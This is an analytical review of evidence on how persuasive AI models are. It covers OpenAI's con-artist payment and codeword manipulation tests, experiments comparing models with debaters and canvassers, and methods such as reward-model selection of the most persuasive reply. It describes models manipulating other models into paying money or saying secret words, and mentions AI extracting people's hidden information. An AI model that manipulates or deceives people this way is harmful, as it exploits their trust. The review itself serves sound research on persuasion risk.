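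| Model | Reasoning model? | Conversations with a payment | Share of the money extracted | Codeword games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 0.7% | 0.1% | 39% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 12% | 3% | 49% |
| o1 | Yes | 27% | 4% | About 20 points above GPT-4o |
| o3-mini, pre-mitigation | Yes | 79% | 9% | 73% |
| Deep research, without web access | Yes | 36% | 21% | 24% |
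| GPT-4.5 | No | 57% | Below 21% | 72% |

The payment rates are poor evidence that reasoning models are better con artists, because they depend so much on how often a model refuses. The pre-mitigation version of o1-mini got a payment in 14.8% of conversations, and the release version in only 0.7%. OpenAI attributed this kind of drop mainly to models refusing to play a con artist. GPT-4o's 1.1% may be low for the same reason, in which case refusals explain more of the gap between it and o1-preview than skill does.

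The codeword game is a better test of ability because it breaks none of OpenAI's rules, so the models have no reason to refuse. o1-preview won almost twice as often as GPT-4o, which seems to be the best evidence in any of these cards that the first reasoning models had improved. The result makes sense because the game rewards planning. A model has to think of a topic in which the codeword would come up naturally, then lead the conversation there without giving itself away.

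OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models appeared to win the game more often. The next two models did not fit this pattern well. The *deep research system card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that deep research won only 24% of the games, fewer than GPT-4o, although the released version of o3-mini won 62%. Two days later, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5 won 72%. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it had no reasoning training and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's other tests of dangerous abilities.

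GPT-4.5 therefore beat every reasoning model that OpenAI had released, both at the codeword game and at getting a payment. Only the pre-mitigation o3-mini, which OpenAI never released, did better. It got a payment 79% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4.5, but led by only one percentage point on codewords. That small lead is probably noise, since OpenAI played just 32 games for each codeword.

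GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to pay by asking for very little, telling it that "even just $2 or $3 from the $100" would help immensely. Deep research persuaded GPT-4o to pay less often, but took far more when it succeeded. It got 21% of the money from 36% of the conversations, or about $58 per payment, compared with about $15 for o1 and $11 for the pre-mitigation o3-mini. Deep research would therefore be more useful for stealing money, and GPT-4.5 for getting a small first favour from as many targets as possible.

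It is doubtful that any of this carries over to people. In the 2024 study, Anthropic tried to replace its human participants with models, but the models' scores did not match people's judgements well. It suggested that models might favour their own arguments or agree with whatever they read. GPT-4o could be showing the same agreeableness when it gives away $3 in response to a polite request. OpenAI was also updating GPT-4o during these months, so it may have been easier or harder to persuade when the later models were tested.

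### How the tests ended

OpenAI dropped the tests with human judges first. The deep research system card omitted the side-by-side comparison, and the GPT-4.5 card omitted the Reddit test as well, so we don't know how GPT-4.5 would have ranked on either. The missing results matter because GPT-4.5 was the obvious model to compare with o1, since it was newer and larger than GPT-4o but was not a reasoning model.

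In both cards, OpenAI said that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It argued that the real-world danger depends not only on how persuasive a piece of writing is, but also on how someone personalises it, how widely they distribute it, and how often people see it. The influence operations it had caught on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. OpenAI also pointed out that deep research was slow and used a lot of computing power, so anyone running a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper model, even a less persuasive one.

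This criticism of the old tests is reasonable, but OpenAI did not replace them with better ones in either card. In April 2025, just before it released o3, it removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks. Most of the evidence on later models comes from experiments that randomly assign people to talk with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on such experiments in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute expects larger models to contribute to further gains in persuasiveness, but thinks that better post-training may well matter more.

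## Are the newest models more persuasive than those of a year or two ago?

Models probably became somewhat more persuasive during 2025, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they can persuade people at all. Few experiments compare a new model with its predecessor on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same experimental design to test 19 models across more than 700 political issues, but the newest of those models date from early 2025.

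Chen and colleagues tested seven models in two experiments later that year, with 19,145 participants. They conclude that recent gains in general ability "drive a substantial increase" in models' political persuasiveness. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2025 could be more persuasive than a campaign advertisement. The evidence that newer models are more persuasive than older ones is much weaker, partly because the researchers changed the design between the two experiments.

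### The two experiments

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 12,988 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person one of two policies. On immigration, a chatbot argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. On the minimum wage, it argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 an hour to $15. A placebo group watched a 30-second video unrelated to politics. On immigration, another group watched a 43-second campaign video in which a person argued for the policy.

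In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. The survey ended each conversation after 500 seconds, and participants then gave their view of the policy. The figures below show how many more people in every hundred took the persuader's side than in the placebo group.

| Persuader, August 2025 | For in-state tuition | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
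| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Each model's margin of error is 2 to 3 points either way, so Claude Sonnet 4 was probably more persuasive than Grok 4. The order of the models between them is unclear.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google soon had newer models, so Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November with 6,157 people. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and retested Grok 4. They kept the two policies and the placebo video but dropped the campaign videos. The chatbot now argued against whatever view the participant held, so every model argued both for and against each policy.

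| Model, November 2025 | For in-state tuition | Against in-state tuition | For a $15 minimum wage | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

Chen and colleagues found an average effect across all four tasks of 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied widely between tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead when arguing for in-state tuition, but GPT-5 did slightly better when arguing against it.

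Every model did better when arguing for a policy than against it. Models may be better at arguing for positions that Democrats favour, or people who initially opposed these policies may have been easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody can randomly assign people their existing opinions.

### Better than an advertisement

On immigration, all four models in the August experiment were clearly more persuasive than the campaign video. Even Grok 4 won over about 5 more people in every hundred than the video did, and the models' average effect was 50% larger than the video's.

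The minimum wage result is less certain, because the video's 5.9 points come from an earlier experiment and were 9.7 before Chen and colleagues reweighted them. The original figure is only 2 points below GPT-4.1's, which is well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 would still be ahead of the video on either figure.

The models also had much more time with participants, who could spend eight minutes answering a chatbot's questions but less than one minute watching a video. The result therefore shows only that a conversation with a model moved people further than one particular advertisement did, not that the models made better arguments. Political campaigns might still care about that, if they could get voters to have the conversation.

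Chen and colleagues also use advertisements to compare models over time. Their earlier study with other researchers, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks...* (2025), tested Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. If Claude 3.5 was as persuasive as the advertisements and every model tested in August 2025 was more persuasive than them, then models seem to have improved in about a year.

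This is some evidence of progress, since the two studies had similar settings and used the same kind of video. But Claude 3.5 may have been a few points more persuasive than the advertisements, and its study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The two studies also had different participants, and adjusting for that alone cut the advertisement's effect by almost 4 points.

### Why the November scores look worse

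The chatbots' measured effect on immigration views fell between the August and November experiments, most likely because the design changed. In August they only had to argue for in-state tuition, which turned out to be much easier than arguing against it. Averaged over the two sides of the argument, Claude's effect fell from 22.4 points in August to 19.3 in November, OpenAI's from 19.0 to 15.8, and Google's from 20.9 to 15.2. Grok 4's effect also fell, from 18.8 to 12.0, even though xAI's entry was the same model both times.

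Comparing only arguments for the same side removes that problem, but the participants still differed. In August the chatbots talked to everyone, including people who already agreed with them, while in November they talked only to people who disagreed, which should have raised the November scores.

When Grok 4 argued against the minimum wage, its effect on the full five-point scale rose from 0.46 of a point in August to 0.56 in November. But on the yes-or-no measure in the tables above, its effect fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percentage points. This may be because the November survey did not let people give a neutral answer before the conversation, so it had no neutral starters who would count as persuaded after only a small shift.

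### A calculation with Grok 4 as the link

One way around this problem is to compare each company's lead over Grok 4 in August with its lead in November. If the new design raised or lowered every model's score by about the same amount, a company's lead should change only if its own model changed. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they publish the estimates required for it.

The arguments against a $15 minimum wage offer the closest match. The chatbots took that side in both experiments, and most of the August participants started out in favour of the increase, as all of the November participants hearing those arguments did. The calculation is:

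**gain = (newer model − Grok 4, in November) − (older model − Grok 4, in August)**

For OpenAI, this is (14.0 − 10.2) − (11.7 − 12.7), or 4.8 percentage points.

| Company | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | −1.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 3.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

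Each gain combines four estimates, each with its own error. If those errors were independent, the gain's margin of error would be 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. OpenAI's standard errors were both 1.1 points in August, and 1.5 and 1.6 points in November, which gives a margin of about 5.3 points. Its true gain could therefore be anywhere from −0.5 to 10.1 points.

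That range is too wide, because the errors are not independent. Every published effect is the average for people who talked to a model minus the average for the same placebo group. If the November placebo group was by chance unusually supportive of the minimum wage, this would raise the apparent effects of GPT-5 and Grok 4 by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Chen and colleagues publish no standard errors for the gaps between models, but the group sizes allow a rough correction. The placebo group was about twice as large as each model's group in August and about the same size in November. If answers varied equally in every group, the placebo group would account for about a third of each squared standard error in August and half in November. Removing the placebo group's share reduces the margin of error for OpenAI to about 3.9 points, so its gain would be between 0.9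 and 8.7 points.

The true margin is probably between 3.9 and 5.3 points. People in the placebo group had little reason to change their minds, so their answers probably varied less than everyone else's, and the correction takes out too much. OpenAI's gain is therefore borderline statistically significant. The gains for Anthropic and Google could easily be due to chance even with the smaller margins of about 4 points each.

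All three gains are positive, but each depends on the same two scores for Grok 4, so they are not independent evidence. If Grok 4 scored low by chance in November, all the other companies would appear to have improved. The same would happen if xAI had changed Grok 4 in the meantime without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The result is weaker on the full five-point scale. OpenAI's gain is 0.07 of a point, with a margin of error of at least 0.11. Anthropic's gain is 0.03, and Google's is almost exactly zero. If GPT-5 were much more persuasive than GPT-4.1, the difference should have been clearer on this scale, because it also captures small changes of mind.

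The immigration results look more impressive. When the models argued for in-state tuition, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.6 points to 12.3, Gemini's from 2.1 to 6.1, and GPT's from 0.2 to 3.4. However, many of the August participants already supported the policy, so no chatbot could convert them, which narrowed the gaps between models. If half of the participants were already supporters, Claude's August lead of 3.6 points would have been about 7 among the rest. Its lead would still have grown by about 5 points, but the one-half figure is a guess.

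The newer models may also have gained by writing more. Claude's median output rose from 644 words per conversation to 769, while Grok 4's fell from 648 to 579. Some of Claude's larger lead may therefore come from making more arguments rather than better ones. GPT-5 wrote the most, at 1,096 words, but its output can't be compared with that of OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 because a technical fault lost the GPT-4.1 conversations. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 wrote slightly less than Grok 4 and still did better.

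The evidence for a gain between these generations is suggestive, and it covers only a short period. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 about four months apart, and Anthropic released its two models a similar time apart. An improvement of 1 or 2 points over four months would be almost impossible to detect in these data, but several in a row could matter a lot.

Testing GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the same experiment would have been much more informative. Judging from the spread of answers in August, about 1,000 people per model would have given a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the gap between the models, small enough to make a gain of 4.8 points clear.

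### The reasoning model that came last

Grok 4, a reasoning model, was usually the least persuasive of the four models. Chen and colleagues' results allow 12 comparisons of the four across the yes-or-no measure and the full scale, and Grok 4 came last in 11. The exception was the yes-or-no measure for the minimum wage in August, where it beat GPT-4.1 by 1 point. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning training, yet it beat Grok 4 on the full scale for both policies.

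Yet Grok 4 was a capable model in general. According to xAI, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. OpenAI's o3 had scored 24.9% a few months earlier. A model that does well on expert-level questions evidently won't always be good at changing people's minds about the minimum wage.

The four companies train their models on different data and with different post-training, which could explain why Grok 4 did worse, so the result doesn't show that reasoning made it less persuasive. But it does count against the view that persuasiveness simply rises with general ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude roughly the same.

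It is also unclear how much thinking the other models did. The paper's appendix includes the chatbots' full prompts but no thinking or effort setting for any model. One of the two prompts included an instruction to "think about how to respond" before writing, but this does not switch on a thinking step. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive models overall, can run with or without a thinking step, so they may not have used one.

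A model that thinks longer might also be at a disadvantage when the survey moves people on after 500 seconds. That probably doesn't explain Grok 4's result, because its median conversation in November had eight turns, the same as for the other three models. The prompt seems to have mattered more, at least for GPT-5, whose average was the highest of all the models under one prompt and nearly the lowest under the other.

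### Tests that cover a longer period

The models Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 are now at least a year old, and their developers have released several newer ones. Linch wrote in October 2026 that it was "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive AI was then, or even three months earlier.

AISI has compared models over a longer period, though on a related skill. It tested how well 35 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, infer what people are hiding in a conversation. The test is part of a research programme with more than 80,000 participants, and AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings that research together. AISI gave every model the same task, which avoids the main problem with the August and November experiments. The models include some from before and some from after the arrival of reasoning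 models.

AI was already good at this kind of task by 2025. In a talk that December, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI described experiments in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to work out what others are hiding. Gausen called AI superhuman at extracting secret information.

Inferring what someone is hiding could help a model persuade them. For example, a homeowner might tell a chatbot that a new bypass would cost too much when they are really worried that traffic noise would lower their home's value. A model that worked this out could talk about noise barriers instead of the budget. A scammer could use the same skill to get someone's password.

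But a model could become better at reading people without becoming better at changing their minds. It might identify the homeowner's worry and have no good answer to it. Models also may not need to read people well to persuade them, as the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* suggests. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. So even a large improvement on AISI's test would only be indirect evidence that newer models are more persuasive.

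*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also holds the method fixed, but it compares the models' text rather than its effect on people. The researchers had used GPT-4o to write explanations for participants, with prompts that called for different kinds of persuasion. They then gave the same prompts to the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and used software to score how positive, subjective and persuasive the writing sounded. The scores differed between models, but the prompts changed the style of all three in broadly the same way.

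This is a useful check on whether findings about GPT-4o's writing style still apply to newer models. It is weak evidence about persuasiveness, because a classifier for persuasive language may give low scores to the messages that work best. A plain statement of an unfamiliar fact might change more minds than an obvious sales pitch, but the classifier has no information about whether the reader already knew the fact. Gausen makes a similar criticism of automated tests in general, arguing that the effect of an argument depends on who reads it and what they already thought.

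## Can they out-persuade skilled humans?

In typed conversation, models can now out-persuade very skilled people. In experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, they moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Much of their lead seems to come from writing a lot in a short time, which older models could also do.

People are a more stable baseline than other models, since a champion debater in 2026 is probably about as good as one in 2024. But the tests changed along with the models, so even if models used to draw with people and now beat them, that doesn't by itself show that the models have improved.

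### Earlier contests

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received personal data about the participant, such as age and education. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2%. This is the same result in a form that makes the effect sound bigger, since 64.4 wins to 35.6 losses is odds of 1.81 to 1. Both figures leave out ties. If half the pairs had tied, GPT-4 would have been the better persuader in only about 32% of all pairs.

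GPT-4's opponents had no particular reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who had secret instructions to push the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

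Quiz takers chose the answer they were pushed toward 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when the persuader argued for a wrong answer and 3.5 points when the answer was right. Human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, many of which people would have chosen anyway, so Claude had little room to do better. Its larger lead with wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was especially good at deception.

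Claude's influence also faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers noticed that Claude's advice was unreliable. A model that is more persuasive than humans in a single conversation might therefore lose that advantage with people who deal with it every day and can check its claims.

These persuaders were motivated but not experts. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate, and Llama won 51.2% of their verdicts. Its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The judges generally rated it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for evidence or originality. Judges' verdicts have the same weakness as OpenAI's ratings of Reddit replies.

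*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from seven papers, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, but the difference was not statistically significant. It would be half a point on a 0 to 100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

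The results behind this average varied a lot, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together explained 82% of these differences. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had only 12 results to explain and none of the three factors was significant on its own.

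Those 12 results also came from early models. Five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four involved GPT-4, and the newest models were from Anthropic's Claude 3 family. Seven of the 12 tested static messages. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that early models were not reliably more persuasive than people, but it can't establish how a newer model would do in a long conversation.

### Champion debaters and tournament winners

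Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance. In four experiments, first published in June 2026 and revised since, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations. They talked with a model or with one of 295 human persuaders, while a control group talked with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

In the first experiment, persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told the models to supply information, the approach that had worked best in the 19-model study. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model, though many could probably guess. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

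The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary British people, recruited online and paid £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. To find more skilled opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top 10% to take part in the study, and 87 did.

The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, and on average they had almost nine years of experience. They voted on which policies everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuader won £1,000. Each debater also earned a bonus per conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Matching the AI would have earned £15, but the average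 bonus was about £8.50.

The table includes two groups from later experiments. The effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
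| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 16 hours' research, 25 practice conversations, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while random laypeople moved them by less than 5, which is a very large gap by the standards of this research. The AI was also over 50% more persuasive than the debaters. These gaps are far larger than chance would produce.

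The debaters were only about 1 point better than the selected laypeople, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps this is because competitive debaters mostly speak and try to impress judges, which is a different skill from changing a stranger's mind in a chat window. The researchers might have found stronger persuaders than champion debaters among people who sell or counsel by text.

A few individuals could also beat the AI even if humans on average do not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, and none was higher than the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below that average. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, so it would understate an outstanding individual's effect. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI at the 5% level,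 fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

That is strong evidence that such people are rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Random laypeople had about eight conversations each and debaters about 18, too few to measure one person's ability well.

The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. It also converted 48% of opponents, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

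### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see the instructions it had been given. They could also reread their earlier conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

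Coaching led the human persuaders to write 19% longer messages and make 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers also handicapped the AI. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only as much as the debaters had, about 51 words. Models didn't follow the length instruction precisely, so the researchers set a new target for each model every day:

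**new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)**

For example, if a model's messages had averaged 60 words halfway through data collection, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

The slowed-down AI lost its lead and had the same persuasive effect as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The next table compares the three. The total words are approximate because they are the length of a reply multiplied by the number of replies.

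| Persuader | Words per reply | Replies | Total words | Checkable claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | 13.8 |
| Slowed-down AI | 51 | 6.4 | 330 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | 61 | 4.7 | 290 | 5 | 9.7 |

This is good evidence that throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, explains most of the AI's lead. The researchers randomly assigned people to the normal or slowed-down AI, so slowing it down must have caused the 4-point drop. The AI and the debaters did equally well when they used about the same number of words. Extra text also seems to have steeply diminishing returns, because the unrestricted AI wrote almost six times as much as the slowed-down version but was only about 40% more persuasive.

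It is less clear why more text helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues favour the explanation that it contains more facts, and they have some evidence. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing down the AI also lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned. Both fell by almost 12 points, compared with 6 or 7 for how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

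But groups that made more claims also wrote more words, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive, or the amount of text also matters. Claims counted if they could be checked, even if they were false, and some models were much less accurate than the human persuaders.

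The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The handicap also raised ratings of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points. If some people trust an obvious machine more on questions of fact, the slowed-down AI would have lost that advantage too. This is probably a minor factor, because earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated had little effect on how persuasive it was.

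A useful further test would speed up the humans, for instance by letting debaters paste in paragraphs prepared beforehand. If they then caught up with the unrestricted AI, the case that throughput explains its advantage would be much stronger.

The tie offers little reassurance about AI persuasion in practice. People who use a model to persuade others have no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before replying, and a human opponent can't type 294 words in one second.

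### Canvassers and the £1 donation

For the third experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues hired 19 professional canvassers from a British firm at £140 an hour. Unlike debaters, canvassers persuade strangers for a living, seeking their support or money, and these 19 had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. On the same ten policies, the AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

The canvassers did slightly worse than the selected laypeople. They had no paid preparation, and the political topics may have suited them less than fundraising would. They also normally talk to people in person, where tone of voice and eye contact may help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better by video or face to face, but cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. That is some evidence that using text didn't put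 humans at a large disadvantage, though a recorded message is quite different from a doorstep conversation.

The fourth experiment tested charity fundraising, the canvassers' own profession. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model that discussed an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of the £1 to Save the Children.

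The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. General facts about the issue had done badly in the petition experiments.

In the latest version of the paper, people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. In the June version, the figures were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

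The finding that AI did better than the canvassers is more solid than the claim that it was "more than 3x" as effective. In the June version, the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence, so a ratio based on it could be very different from three. The gap between Claude and the canvassers was much more certain, between 6.4 and 15.1 pence.

Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques they were asked about, including six that it had no instructions to use. For example, they rated it higher for getting people to plan how they would donate and for building up from small commitments. Claude may have used these techniques, but people who enjoy a conversation also tend to rate every aspect of it highly.

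Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, because the canvassers were only asking for fractions of a pound. According to AppcoUK's own records, it raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, so even a participant who gave the whole bonus gave less than 3% of what the average donor gave. Someone might willingly give 20 pence of a bonus they had just received but still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

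The objection applies less to the comparison between Claude and the canvassers, because both asked for the same small sums. Still, the experiment left out much of what makes a canvasser good at the job, such as getting a stranger to stop and trust them with bank details. It is therefore good evidence that a model can raise more than canvassers when asking for small sums in a chat, but only weak evidence that it would raise more for Save the Children.

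### Did the newer models do better?

Newer models had at most a modest advantage in these experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used six models and describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 at the top, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the paper also puts a Claude model first.

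Anthropic's newer model did better than its model from the year before. OpenAI's trend is much less clear, because Clark lists GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 together without ranking them, although OpenAI first released GPT-4o almost two years earlier. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o during that time, which may have narrowed the gap. Grok 4.20 was one of the newest models and still trailed Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, so which company made a model seems to have mattered at least as much as when it was released.

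The experiments were not designed to rank models. Excluding conversations with human persuaders, the first three experiments had about 10,900 conversations, split among the six models, the slowed-down AI and the control group. That leaves fewer than 1,900 per model, probably too few to reliably detect a 1-point difference.

Timing is also a problem, because the first experiment began in October 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 came out in 2026, so they can only have joined later. If they had been far more persuasive than the earlier models, the AI's overall effect should have grown from one experiment to the next. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no meaningful difference between experiments, although a weak result for Grok 4.20 could have offset a strong one for Claude Opus 4.6.

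The change from a draw in the 2025 meta-analysis to a clear win in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it looks. By Linch's account, every model beat the humans, which would include GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If GPT-4o can beat champion debaters when given 14 minutes and a good prompt, longer conversations and better instructions probably explain much of the change.

Writing speed supports the same conclusion, because models could already write hundreds of words in seconds in 2023. A newer model would gain from that speed only by including more facts or writing more, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

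A reply that comes within a second leaves almost no time for a thinking step, so at least some of the models that beat the champion debaters in the first experiment were probably doing little or no reasoning before they answered.

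## Does the thinking step make a model more persuasive, or is it size and training?

Nobody knows whether the thinking step makes a model more persuasive to people, because no published experiment seems to have switched it on and off in the same model and measured how far people's opinions moved. In tests where the audience was another model, thinking made some models slightly more persuasive and others less so. The evidence on other causes is much stronger. Changes to post-training and prompting have each made models 2 to 3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, while ten times as much computing power in pre-training adds about 1.6 points.

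To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it | Done with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking step | One model with thinking on or off | No |
| Reasoning training | Two copies of a model, only one trained to reason | No |
| Size | Models of different sizes with the same post-training | Yes |
| Post-training | One base model with different post-training | Yes |
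| Instructions | One model with different prompts | Yes |
| Amount of information | One model with a limit on how many claims it makes | Partly |

The "partly" refers to the slowed-down AI that only tied with coached debaters, because that test did not isolate the number of facts.

### Size matters less than post-training

The best evidence on size comes from the 19-model study, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran as three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They measured size by the computing power used in pre-training, and estimated that the largest model took roughly 60,000 times as much as the smallest.

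To keep post-training constant, the researchers trained open models of different sizes on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing power raised the persuasive effect by 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Across all the models in the study, the increase was 1.6 points.

The pattern was much weaker among models that companies had post-trained themselves, where a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of only 0.3 points (plausible range −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4o changed opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did, although those two models were probably much larger.

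The most telling comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. They were probably the same size, but the March version was 3.5 points more persuasive. On the study's trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI has not said exactly what it changed, so "post-training" here means every difference other than size.

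GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this gain did not come from a thinking step. GPT-5's apparent gain over GPT-4.1 might not have come from one either.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive. They first trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

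Their second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies:

1. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far.
2. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

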